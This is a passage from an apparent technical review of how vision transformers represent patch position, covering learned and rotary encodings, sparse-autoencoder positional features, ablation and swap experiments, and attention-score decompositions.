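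Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with this structure built in, using one half of each position vector for the row and the other half for the column. A linear classifier fitted to five pictures per ImageNet class reached 64.0% accuracy with these embeddings and 64.2% with the ordinary ones. They attribute the lack of improvement to the ordinary vectors learning the two-dimensional layout anyway. Adding the vectors again before every layer didn't help either (64.0%), so a single addition at the input seems to be enough.

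The pattern also appears in other models. *Learning from Synthetic InSAR with Vision Transformers* (2022) reports the same similarity by distance, row and column in DeiT, the predecessor of DeiT-III. *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that three directions explain 54.6% of the variance of DeiT-S's position vectors, and that a projection to two or three dimensions still shows the layout of the patches. In *Long Range Arena* (2020), a transformer that read small greyscale images pixel by pixel learned similar vectors for nearby pixels, although it preserved vertical closeness better than horizontal.

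Dosovitskiy and colleagues got visibly different patterns from different training settings, and larger grids sometimes showed a wave-like structure. Individual embeddings, such as the corner ones that may start DINOv2's attention sinks, can also break the overall pattern.

### The first two blocks

Mannes and colleagues traced position information through four ViT-B models with absolute position embeddings. They used the supervised model, DINO and two other supervised models: AugReg, trained with strong data augmentation and regularization, and SAM, trained with sharpness-aware minimization.

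They first used SSDC and the permutation test to look for the depth at which the spatial order of the tokens forms. In the supervised model, the order was present at the input and had reached 93% of its peak after two blocks. The other three models had reached 54–90% of their peaks by then.

Activation patching pointed to the first block's MLP. The researchers ran each picture through the supervised model twice, once with its patches in order and once with them shuffled, then copied a single layer's output from the normal run into the shuffled one. Copying the first MLP's output closed 80–83% of the SSDC gap between the two runs, measured after the last block. So the network reworks the added vectors almost immediately rather than carrying them along unchanged.

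Some of the gap could reflect image content, since neighbouring patches look alike in normal order. To rule this out, Mannes and colleagues copied the MLP output from a different picture. SSDC recovered just as well (0.732, compared with 0.715), while accuracy fell from 48.3% to 0.6%. However, neighbouring patches look alike in the other picture too, which weakens this control. Their test with the average output over many pictures is more convincing, because the average contains no particular picture's content and SSDC was still 0.56. When they shuffled the positions of the copied outputs, SSDC was only 0.260.

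### Twenty features that tile the grid

Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the four models, using the residual stream after the first two blocks (the input to block 2, counting from zero). Each autoencoder represents a token with 64 active features out of 3,840 and leaves 11–14% of the variance unexplained.

They then searched for features tied to rows or columns:

1. For each of the 196 positions, shortlist the features that are more active there than elsewhere, on average over many pictures.
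2. Compute each feature's row selectivity, which is its mean activation in its most active row divided by its mean over the whole grid, and its column selectivity in the same way.
3. Keep the most row-selective and the most column-selective feature for that position.

On a grid of 14 rows, a feature's row selectivity is 1 if it is equally active everywhere, 7 if it is equally active in two rows and inactive in the rest, and 14 if it is active in only one row.

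This procedure could have selected up to 392 features, but it selected the same ones at many positions, leaving only 20 in the supervised model, 18 in DINO, 20 in AugReg and 24 in SAM. The supervised model has ten row features and ten column features. Nine of the row features each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the column features do the same for columns. Together, the bands cover the grid in order, without gaps or overlaps. The tenth feature of each kind was selected only at scattered positions. For example, the patch at row 1, column 5 belongs to row feature 3350 and column feature 1921. These features were active in the same bands on pictures of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, and the bands stayed in place when the researchers shuffled the patches.

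Nine row bands and nine column bands give only 81 combinations for 196 patches, so a patch's bands don't determine its exact position. The features probably overlap enough to make up for this. Each is active on 14–31% of tokens, or two to four full rows or columns, so the relative strength of two neighbouring features could indicate a position between them.

The search method itself favours bands. A feature that rises evenly from zero in the top row to its maximum in the bottom row has a selectivity of only 2, so it would rank below any reasonably sharp band. The patterns in the other models were also a little less clear. One of SAM's row features had a second band elsewhere on the grid, and one of DINO's column features was weak and diffuse.

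### Removing the features

To test what depends on these features, Mannes and colleagues set them to zero at block 2 and trained linear probes to predict each patch's exact position. They shuffled the patch contents first, so that a probe couldn't use regularities such as sky at the top. These are the results for the supervised model:

| What the probe receives | Exact position correct |
| --- | --- |
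| Original token | 99.99% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction, nothing removed | 99.7% |
| 20 random features zeroed | 99.1% |
| 4 positional features zeroed | 95.9% |
| 8 positional features zeroed | 60.5% |
| 12 positional features zeroed | 44.0% |
| All 20 positional features zeroed | 22.9% |

After the full set was removed, accuracy was 4.3% in DINO, 29.3% in AugReg and 11.3% in SAM. SSDC fell to 0.23 or less in all four models, but most of that drop came when the last few features were removed. Removing a few bands makes neighbours hard to tell apart, but near patches can remain more alike than far ones until almost every band is gone.

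The random set in the table is a weak control because half of the autoencoder's features are active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so zeroing 20 at random often removes very little. Mannes and colleagues therefore also drew sets of features that matched the positional ones in how often and how strongly they were active. Zeroing these sets left both the probe's results and SSDC close to their values under the unmodified reconstruction.

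Rows and columns turned out to be separable. For this test, the researchers fitted regressions that predict a patch's row or column coordinate, scored by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| Model | Row $R^2$, reconstruction | Row $R^2$, row features zeroed | Column $R^2$, reconstruction | Column $R^2$, column features zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
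| Supervised | 0.990 | 0.515 | 0.990 | 0.705 |
| DINO | 0.976 | 0.137 | 0.954 | 0.134 |
| AugReg | 0.987 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.557 |
| SAM | 0.972 | 0.432 | 0.973 | 0.266 |

Zeroing one axis's features never pushed the other axis's score below 0.92, and the largest drop was 0.055, in DINO. So it is possible to remove information about a patch's row and keep information about its column, or the reverse. In the supervised model, though, zeroing the row and column features still left a good deal of information about both.

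### How position fades with depth

The probes gave no sign that later blocks restore what the edit removed:

| Model | Entering block 2, intact | Entering block 11, intact | Entering block 2, features zeroed | Entering block 11, features zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 100.0% | 8.1% | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 96.6% | 68.8% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AugReg | 99.9% | 35.3% | 28.4% | 4.1% |
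| SAM | 100.0% | 91.3% | 11.3% | 11.7% |

(These probes come from a separate run, so the values at block 2 differ slightly from those above.)

This is to be expected, because the network adds position only at the input, whereas rotary models apply it again in every block. DINO and SAM provide the best evidence because they normally keep precise positions until the end, so a repair would have been easy to see. The supervised model loses exact position even without intervention, so a probe at block 11 would have found little of it either way.

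*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the same fading with a different method. It splits the token at position $p$ of picture $x$ into three parts,

$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_{pos}^{(p)} + \mu_{con}^{(p)}(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all pictures and positions, and $\mu_{pos}^{(p)}$ is the average over pictures at position $p$, minus $\mu$. The last term is whatever remains, and varies with the picture. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the position parts of the 196 patches had collapsed almost onto a line by layer 5, at least along their three main directions. In a DINOv2 of the same size, they still formed a two-dimensional sheet in the last layer.

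The DINOv2 sheet also becomes simpler with depth. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) could decode exact positions up to layer 8 of DINOv2-B, after which accuracy collapsed. The directions their probes used to distinguish positions spanned many dimensions in the early layers but only two in the last ones. Two dimensions are enough to encode a row and a column, but probably too coarsely to separate neighbouring patches reliably.

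*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* links the difference between its two models to self-supervised training. The four models that Mannes and colleagues studied suggest that other factors also matter, because SAM, which was trained with labels, retained position information better than the self-supervised DINO did.

### The swap test

A probe shows only that position information is available. Zeroing a feature gives the later layers tokens unlike any they received in training, which can reduce accuracy regardless of what the feature encoded. Mannes and colleagues therefore also replaced the positional features with actual values taken from elsewhere.

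Write a token at block 2 as $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, with feature strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$ as before, and $e$ for the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For the set $S$ of positional features, the edited token is

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i,$$

where the new strengths $f'_i$ come from another token. All other features stay as they were, and so does the error $e$. If $f'_i = f_i$, the token is exactly the original one, so the autoencoder's imperfections can't affect the result.

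One version takes the new strengths for the patch at row 1, column 5 from the same position in a different picture. The features for that row and column are active there too, so the patch keeps its correct position, but anything the features encode about the picture changes. The other version takes the strengths from a different position in the same picture, such as row 10, column 2. The patch keeps its own image content, but its positional features now place it at row 10, column 2.

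This is ImageNet accuracy after each edit, with the error $e$ kept throughout (DINO has no classifier):

| Edit at block 2 | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Features from the same place in another picture | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Features from another place in the same picture | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Positional features zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
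| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

Moving the features within a picture cost 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than exchanging them between pictures, which cost at most 0.7. The paired standard errors of this difference are 0.7 points for the supervised model and 1.5 for SAM. (The researchers hadn't kept the per-picture results for AugReg.)

The comparison isolates position because the two edits are the same in nearly every other respect. Both change the same features, insert values that the network produced, and leave the pixels alone. Only the edit within a picture gives patches the wrong position. Exchanging features between pictures would also do damage if editing itself were harmful, or if the features held much information about what a picture shows. Mannes and colleagues also chose the features by where on the grid they were active, without looking at their effect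 on the label.

The supervised model classified 54 of the first 64 validation pictures correctly. It still classified all 54 correctly after the exchange between pictures, but only 35 after the swap within a picture, when it misclassified a coffee pot as a water jug, for example.

A wrong position was worse than a missing one in all three models, most clearly in SAM. This may be partly because the error $e$ still contains information about the true position, so a token carries two conflicting signals after the swap.

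### What the autoencoder misses

The drop in decoding accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9% depends on the probe receiving only the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the same features but kept the error $e$, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the probe recovered exact positions 67.2% of the time in the supervised model, 84.4% in DINO, 93.2% in AugReg and 57.0% in SAM. With the features intact, the reconstruction alone also gives nearly perfect positions, so the network stores largely the same position information in both the 20 or so features and the error.

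SSDC stayed low in this test, between 0.07 and 0.25. The two measures can disagree because the probe needs only a distinct vector for each position, while SSDC is high only when neighbouring positions have similar vectors. When Mannes and colleagues randomly reassigned the learned position vectors to patches, a probe still decoded exact position almost perfectly, while SSDC was about 0.01. The position information that remains outside the features may likewise identify positions without reflecting which ones are close together.

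Mannes and colleagues conclude that the features account for the spatial structure and for most of its effect on classification. The claim about classification seems too strong. Reassigning the whole position table lowered accuracy to 28.5% in the supervised model, 29.7% in AugReg and 23.1% in SAM. Scrambling the features at block 2 caused only about half of that loss (48–55%). The comparison is rough because reassigning the table also disturbs the first two blocks, while scrambling the features does not. The rest of the loss could come from those blocks or from position information outside the features.

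The number 20 also shouldn't be taken too literally. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on the output tokens of DINOv2-B and found three features that were active across the entire dataset. These features marked whether a patch lay towards the left, the right or the bottom. Narrow bands at block 2 are compatible with three broad regions at the output, since position has shrunk to about two dimensions by the end of DINOv2-B. But the two studies also used different models and autoencoders, and Mannes and colleagues' search would have missed broad features like these.

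Fel and colleagues also point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders find different features from one training run to the next, and used a variant designed to avoid this. Mannes and colleagues trained one ordinary autoencoder per model. Similar bands appeared in four separately trained networks, so the general pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a second autoencoder might divide the same grid into different bands.

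All four networks are of Base size and received pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so every result is for the same 14 by 14 grid of patches. Larger pictures need interpolated position vectors, and the experiments don't show whether the bands would then stretch with the picture.

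## Rotary position encoding and how position is rebuilt

Every block of a rotary model rotates the queries and keys before comparing them. Position enters only through the resulting attention scores, so there is no position table to inspect.

### The rotation rule

Take two of the 64 numbers in a query and the matching two in a key, and treat each pair as a point in a plane. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the matrix that turns a point by the angle $\alpha$. The encoding turns the query of a patch in row $r$ by $r\theta$ and the key of a patch in row $r'$ by $r'\theta$. Their dot product is then

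$$\left(R(r\theta)\,q\right)\cdot\left(R(r'\theta)\,k\right) = q^\top R(r\theta)^\top R(r'\theta)\,k = q^\top R\!\left((r'-r)\theta\right)k,$$

because turning back by one angle and forward by another amounts to a single turn by the difference.

Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees and both the query and the key are $(1, 0)$ before rotation. If the query is in row 3 and the key in row 5, the query turns by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$ and the key by 150 degrees to $(-0.87, 0.5)$. Their dot product is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. If the query is in row 8 and the key in row 10, they become $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, and their dot product is again 0.5.

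In this example, a key two rows above the query scores the same as one two rows below. Heo and colleagues point out that a head can still learn to give higher scores to one direction, because its query and key matrices can add a fixed angle. If the key before rotation is $(0.5, -0.87)$, which is $(1, 0)$ turned back by 60 degrees, it scores 1 when it is two rows below the query and −0.5 when it is two rows above.

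At 30 degrees per row, the scores repeat after 12 rows, and the grid has 14. The encoding therefore uses many planes with different angles. The 64 numbers of a ViT-B head form 32 planes, of which 16 turn with the row and 16 with the column. In the version that Heo and colleagues call axial, plane $t$ of each axis turns by

$$\theta_t = 100^{-t/16}\ \text{radians per step}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, 15.$$

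The fastest plane turns by about 57 degrees per row, and the slowest by less than one degree, or about 10 degrees from the top of the grid to the bottom. The head adds up the dot products of all 32 planes.

Each plane responds to only one axis, so for a given query and key, the score is the sum of a term for the vertical offset and a term for the horizontal offset. Heo and colleagues argue that this handles diagonal directions poorly. They tried planes that rotate with a learned mixture of row and column, which gave better ImageNet accuracy at every resolution. The experiments below that switch off rotations all use models that divide their planes between the axes.

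A rotation can be computed for any row number, so a larger picture needs no interpolated position vectors. A ViT-S trained at 224 pixels scored 80.9% on ImageNet with mixed rotations and 80.4% with learned position vectors. On 512-pixel pictures, it scored 79.1% with mixed rotations and 75.4% with learned vectors.

*DINOv3* describes a variant in which the coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, whatever its size. Training randomly shrinks or stretches this range by a factor of up to two, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to resolution and scale.

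### Where absolute position comes from

If all patches moved down by three rows, none of the scores between them would change. Yet absolute position can be decoded accurately from the output of some rotary models, though barely from others. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear regressions to predict a patch's coordinates from its output token. They used microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so that image content would reveal little about position. A small DINOv3 model reached an $R^2$ of 0.97, higher than any of the models with learned position vectors, but EVA02, a supervised rotary model, reached only 0.09.

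Mannes and colleagues looked for the source in four rotary models: a ViT-B and a ViT-S released by Heo and colleagues, DINOv3-B, and a second ViT-B, called the "pooling model" below. The pooling model has one register but no class token, and it classifies by averaging its patch tokens. They considered two possible sources.

The first exception to the offset rule is the tokens in front of the patches. The models do not rotate these tokens, so only the patch's query turns. If the query and the class token's key are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation and the rotation is 30 degrees per row, the score is 0 for a patch in row 3 and −0.87 for a patch in row 5. An unrotated token behaves like a patch at coordinate zero, which is the corner of the grid in Heo and colleagues' formula and the centre of the picture in DINOv3.

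The second source is the edge of the picture. If a head gives equal scores to a patch and the one directly above it, and almost nothing to the rest, its output in most rows is an even blend of the two patches' values. A patch in the top row has no patch above it, so it gets back only its own value, and that difference marks the top row. A similar head in the next block could then mark the second row because the patches above it are already marked, and later blocks could continue inwards in the same way. This is one possible mechanism, and no experiment has traced it in a trained model.

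The decoding results are consistent with this. At block 4 (counting from zero), probes that predicted each patch's row or column out of 14 were right for 95–100% of patches on the edge but only 14–56% in the centre. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge. Some of this gap would appear with any probe, since an edge row has only one neighbouring row to be confused with.

Blocking attention from the patches to the unrotated tokens and shuffling the patch contents gives stronger evidence, because only the edge of the grid can then distinguish one absolute position from another. Probes still placed 72–91% of edge patches correctly, so the border does serve as a reference point for absolute position.

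It isn't the only one, however. Blocking those tokens also made exact positions much harder to decode and weakened the spatial order of the tokens, measured here by SSDC on shuffled patches:

| Model | Exact position at block 4, intact | Exact position at block 4, blocked | SSDC at block 4, intact | SSDC at block 4, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heo ViT-B | 28.4% | 11.5% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
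| Heo ViT-S | 15.6% | 7.2% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Pooling model | 31.6% | 13.5% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| DINOv3-B | 31.9% | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.19 |

When Mannes and colleagues blocked DINOv3's class token and four registers, the model lost four-fifths of its SSDC at block 4. They attribute the loss to the registers, but because they blocked the class token as well, the registers' own share is unknown. By block 11, the other three models had recovered their usual SSDC without these tokens, while DINOv3 had reached only 0.54, compared with 0.85 normally.

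Another experiment by Pawlowsky and colleagues is consistent with the role of the border. They replaced the position vectors of a small DINOv2 with a penalty on attention that grows with distance, and measured distance as if opposite edges of the picture were joined, so that no patch was closer to an edge than any other. After fine-tuning, the $R^2$ for position fell from 0.86 to −0.06, slightly worse than always guessing the average. But the missing edge may not be the whole explanation, because the penalty also carries no information about direction, and the researchers zeroed the four most positional dimensions during fine-tuning.

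*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traced absolute position in rotary language models to two sources. One is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of terms in the softmax increases with the token's position. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself and provides a fixed reference. Vision transformers normally have no causal mask. Neither does the rotary text encoder in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), where a probe for position among 512 tokens reached an $R^2$ of only 0.06 to 0.32. Most of those tokens are far from either end of the text, whereas no patch in a 14-by-14 grid is more than six steps from an edge.

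Absolute position can interfere with tasks that compare pictures. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv3 matches patches on the left of one picture to patches on the left of an unrelated one, mostly where the second picture shows plain background. They passed an image of pure noise through the model, found the main directions along which its tokens varied, and removed those directions from the tokens of real pictures. This improved the matching of corresponding points between pictures by up to 6.6 percentage points.

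The bias was much weaker in DINOv2 than in DINOv3. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that it comes from Gram anchoring, the training loss that keeps patch similarities stable. Pawlowsky and colleagues instead point to the repeated rotations, because individual dimensions become more positional with depth in DINOv3 and less positional in DINOv2. The two models differ in both the loss and the rotations, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

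### Switching off the rotations

Rotations are easier to remove cleanly than learned position vectors. Setting a plane's angle to zero leaves the rest of the head's computation intact, and researchers can do this for one axis, one head or a range of blocks. Mannes and colleagues first removed all row rotations or all column rotations, and trained probes at block 4 on shuffled patches (chance is 7.1%):

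| Model | Row, intact | Row, row rotations off | Row, column rotations off | Column, intact | Column, row rotations off | Column, column rotations off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heo ViT-B | 65.5% | 7.8% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| Heo ViT-S | 36.0% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 7.9% |
| Pooling model | 69.7% | 7.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| DINOv3-B | 75.4% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 8.3% |

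The drop to chance was inevitable, because once the patches are shuffled and the row rotations removed, nothing distinguishes one row from another. The informative result is that the other axis was almost unaffected. Removing 16 random planes instead left both axes well above chance in the two models tested.

The next experiment switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6 on. On a scale where 0 is the model without any rotations and 1 is the intact model, SSDC had returned to between 0.50 and 0.71 by block 11 in all four models. The result depends on which blocks lose their rotations:

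| Blocks without rotations | Heo ViT-B, SSDC at block 11 | DINOv3-B, SSDC at block 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 4–11 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The models differ clearly in the last row. All four reach at least 68% of their peak SSDC by block 4. If rotations stop there, DINOv3 keeps much of this structure to the end, while the ViT-B from Heo and colleagues loses almost all of it, so that model evidently needs continued rotations to maintain its spatial order.

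Mannes and colleagues call the recovery "rebuilding". The late blocks apply their rotations in normal operation too, so they may do much the same work whether or not the early blocks have already done it. This explanation is simpler than the one the word may suggest, that the network detects a loss and repairs it.

When the rotations for only one axis were missing from blocks 0 to 5, the model rebuilt position along that axis less completely. Probes at block 11 recovered 21–47% of their normal advantage over the model without rotations. Every model recovered row position better than column position, though the difference in DINOv3 was tiny.

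### Heads that restore one axis

To find out which heads are responsible, Mannes and colleagues repeated the recovery experiment but also kept one head's rotations off in blocks 6 to 11. Usually, an important head mainly restored position along one axis. With head 6's rotations off in Heo and colleagues' ViT-B, the row probe's score fell by 5.2 percentage points and the column probe's by 0.1. With head 2's rotations off in DINOv3, the column probe's score fell by 9.3 points and the row probe's by 0.9. Another DINOv3 head affected both axes about equally, and the top head of the ViT-S affected neither by more than the measurement noise of 1.2 points.

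"Head 6" means the head numbered 6, counting from zero, in each of six blocks. These six heads share no weights, so the experiment removes a group of heads that happen to have the same number. Their attention patterns don't explain how they restore position either. In all four models, the two most important rebuilding heads attended to closer patches than the two heads that contributed most to the early structure.

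The same groups also affect classification. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the three models with a classifier. The main rebuilding head is the one whose absence reduced the recovery of SSDC most, so the researchers chose it before measuring accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Rotations off in blocks 0–5 | Further loss without the main rebuilding head | Loss without the same head, early rotations intact | All rotations off |
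| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heo ViT-B | 84.6% | 70.5% | 4.3 points | 0.5 points | 38.8% |
| Heo ViT-S | 81.3% | 48.7% | 7.6 points | 1.2 points | 24.0% |
| Pooling model | 83.9% | 56.3% | 5.7 points | 0.4 points | 29.5% |

When the early rotations were missing, no other head in these models accounted for as large a loss of accuracy as the chosen head. If SSDC were unrelated to a head's importance for classification, the chosen head would have a 1 in 864 chance of ranking first in all three models. The next head was close behind, though, with losses of 3.4, 6.5 and 4.9 points. A run on a different set of 5,000 pictures gave similar losses for the main heads.

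Replacing the main head's rotations with those of shuffled positions did about as much harm as removing them. Shuffled rotations are at least of a kind familiar from training, so the harm doesn't seem to come just from giving attention unfamiliar queries and keys. Correct positions seem to matter, at least while the early rotations are missing.

With the early rotations intact, each model had one or two other heads whose removal reduced accuracy more than removing the main rebuilding head did. That head ranks first only after the early blocks have lost position, so the experiment is better evidence of what the network can fall back on than of what it normally relies on.

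### Stored position and recomputed position

Mannes and colleagues describe learned embeddings as storage and rotary encoding as recomputation. They support this distinction with three comparisons.

**Where spatial structure first appears** The fairest comparison is between DeiT-III, which uses learned embeddings, and Heo and colleagues' rotary ViT-B, because they share a training recipe and have nearly the same accuracy (84.58% and 84.64%). DeiT-III's SSDC is 0.57 before the first block, rises to 0.84 in the middle of the network and falls to 0.38 at block 11. The rotary model's SSDC starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.46. Attention adds spatial structure in the first eight blocks of the rotary model, but only in the first three of the supervised model with learned embeddings.

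The sparse autoencoders found about 20 row and column features in models with absolute position encoding, but nothing similar in rotary models. On the selectivity scale, where 1 means a feature is equally active everywhere, the absolute models' features averaged 5.2 to 9.8, while no rotary feature exceeded 3.4.

This is weak evidence that rotary models have no positional features. Merely passing the tokens through the autoencoder raised SSDC by up to 0.214 in Heo and colleagues' ViT-B, so the tool is unreliable there. The selectivity score is also higher for narrow bands than for even slopes, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found single dimensions of DINOv3 that closely follow such a slope across the picture. Rotary models may therefore store position in a form that the score does not detect.

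After the researchers zeroed the positional features at block 2, neither SSDC nor decoding accuracy made a lasting recovery in absolute models. In rotary models, 50–71% of the SSDC came back. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because only the rotary models got their source of position back. This design made some recovery possible, but how much returns, and through which heads, depends on what the network has learned.

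The comparisons broadly support the distinction, but it isn't absolute. DINOv3 recomputes position in every block and also retains much of what its first blocks produced. Except for the pair that shares a training recipe, the models also differ in how they were trained, and all are Small or Base size.

### A model with both encodings

Heo and colleagues also trained models that used both learned position vectors and rotations. The combination helped most on small pictures. At 96 pixels, a ViT-S reached 58.5% with both, 55.7% with mixed rotations alone and 35.4% with learned vectors alone. At 512 pixels, the combination reached 78.5%, slightly below the 79.1% for rotations alone.

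Such a hybrid allows a comparison within a single network. Mannes and colleagues removed each position signal in turn from a ViT-B:

| Hybrid ViT-B | Exact position decoded at block 4 | SSDC at block 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 85.1% | 0.43 |
| Rotations removed | 88.6% | 0.09 |
| Position vectors removed | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| Both removed | 0.8% | – |

The learned vectors supply spatial order in the early blocks, and the rotations supply it in the later ones. Without the rotations, SSDC stayed close to normal through block 6 and then collapsed. Without the learned vectors, it stayed near zero until block 3 and then climbed almost to its usual level.

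Removing the hybrid's rotations made exact position slightly easier to decode at block 4, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. Heo and colleagues' rotary-only ViT-B fell to a similar level, 38.8%, when removing all its rotations left it with no position signal. The hybrid's learned vectors were still decodable, but apparently they barely compensated for the loss. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the hybrid started about four points lower.

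A likely reason is that the hybrid's heads had learned to compare queries and keys after rotation. A token's exact row and column may not help a head that selects patches by their offset. The later collapse in SSDC suggests that position may also have become less available after block 4. So even when position can be decoded accurately early in the network, the remaining blocks may not be able to use it to classify the picture.

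## Content and position in the attention between two patches

In a model with learned position vectors, each patch enters the first block as the sum of a content vector $x_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. The attention score between two patches therefore depends on their content, their positions, and combinations of the two. Shi and colleagues separate these influences by multiplying out the two sums.

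### Four terms in one score

Let $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ combine a head's query and key matrices. Leaving out normalization and biases, the score that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

$$\frac{(x_i+p_i)^\top M\,(x_j+p_j)}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{1}{8}\left(x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M x_j + p_i^\top M p_j\right).$$

In order, these are the content–content, content–position, position–content and position–position terms, with the query patch named first.

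Take a row of four patches, A to D. A and D show fur, coded as $x = 1$, and B and C show grass, coded as $x = -1$. Their position vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.87)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so closer patches have more similar vectors. Write $p^{(1)}$ for the first number of a position vector. The table shows the attention weights that A and D give to the four patches when a head has only one of the terms:

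| Term | Score | From A to A, B, C, D | From D to A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content–content | $2x_ix_j$ | 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 |
| Content–position | $-2x_i\,p_j^{(1)}$ | 0.01, 0.03, 0.26, 0.70 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.26, 0.70 |
| Position–content | $2p_i^{(1)}x_j$ | 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 |
| Position–position | $2\,p_i \cdot p_j$ | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.26, 0.70 |

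The content–content term makes fur attend to fur at any distance. The position–position term makes each patch attend to itself and its neighbour, whatever they show. This term favours neighbours because the head compares the position vectors directly; with a different $M$, it could favour the patch two rows up. The content–position term makes both fur patches attend to the right end of the row, and would make grass patches attend to the left end. The position–content term makes A attend to fur and D to grass, although both A and D show fur.

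A head needs something on the query side that all patches share in order to attend to the same place from every patch. If fur had the value 3 and grass the value 1, instead of 1 and −1, the content–position term would make both kinds of patch attend to D. A bias in the query can have the same effect.

When a head's attention score is a sum of several terms, the softmax multiplies their effects, because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. With both the content–content and the position–position term, A gives B a weight of 0.007 and D a weight of 0.018. B loses weight because it shows grass, and D because it is far away. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this product to study language models. It defines a head's positional kernel as the attention weights that the position part would produce alone. In the first layer, it reports kernels that favour nearby words, kernels that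 decline slowly with distance, and kernels that are nearly uniform.

### The average score as a position kernel

Shi and colleagues also describe position as a kernel, but theirs is an average over pictures. Suppose content vectors average to zero. Each mixed term contains content only once, so it averages to zero too:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_i^\top M p_j\right] = \mathbb{E}[x_i]^\top M p_j = 0.$$

They conclude that the average score mostly follows the position–position term, $p_i^\top M p_j$. For rotary encoding, they derive an average score of $\lambda\cos(\Delta\theta)$ per plane, where $\Delta$ is the offset between the patches, $\theta$ is the angle per step, and $\lambda$ depends on the head. They present the kernel as an aid to thinking, not an exact result.

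These assumptions may not always hold. Shi and colleagues justify the zero average partly by layer normalization, but normalization centres the numbers within each token, while the argument requires each dimension to average zero across pictures. If every content vector were $(1, -1)$, each would be centred, but the first dimension would average 1. The content–content term need not average to zero, because neighbouring patches often look alike. The derivation for rotary encoding also assumes that a term depending on the sine of the angle averages to zero, which leaves a cosine that is the same for a patch above and a patch below. The sine term doesn't average to zero in a head that attends more to patches in one direction than in the opposite one.

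Shi and colleagues reduced the strength of the position signal in 14 models. Similarity between tokens then depended less on distance, and the tokens became more alike overall, except in BEiT, which hardly changed. This fits the idea of a spatial kernel, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the similarity of tokens, not their attention scores.

### Attention by position alone

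A network could also keep only the position–position term. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, studied such networks to find out why training gives related positions similar vectors. Their "positional attention" computes queries and keys from the position vectors, and values from the patch contents, so each head's attention weights are the same for every picture.

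Suppose the grid divides into groups $S_1, \dots, S_L$ of $C$ positions each. The groups may be compact squares, but their members can also lie far apart. A network has learned *patch association* if, for every position $i$ in every group $S_\ell$,

$$\mathrm{Top}_C\,\{p_i \cdot p_j\}_j = S_\ell.$$

In words, the $C$ position vectors with the largest dot products with $p_i$ are exactly those of its own group.

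The proof uses artificial pictures with a label $y$ of 1 or −1. In each picture, all patches in one randomly chosen group contain the signal $y\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed feature vector. Each patch outside that group has a small chance of containing $w$ or $-w$, both equally likely. All patches also contain noise at right angles to $w$. The groups are small compared with the grid, and the stray features outnumber those in the chosen group.

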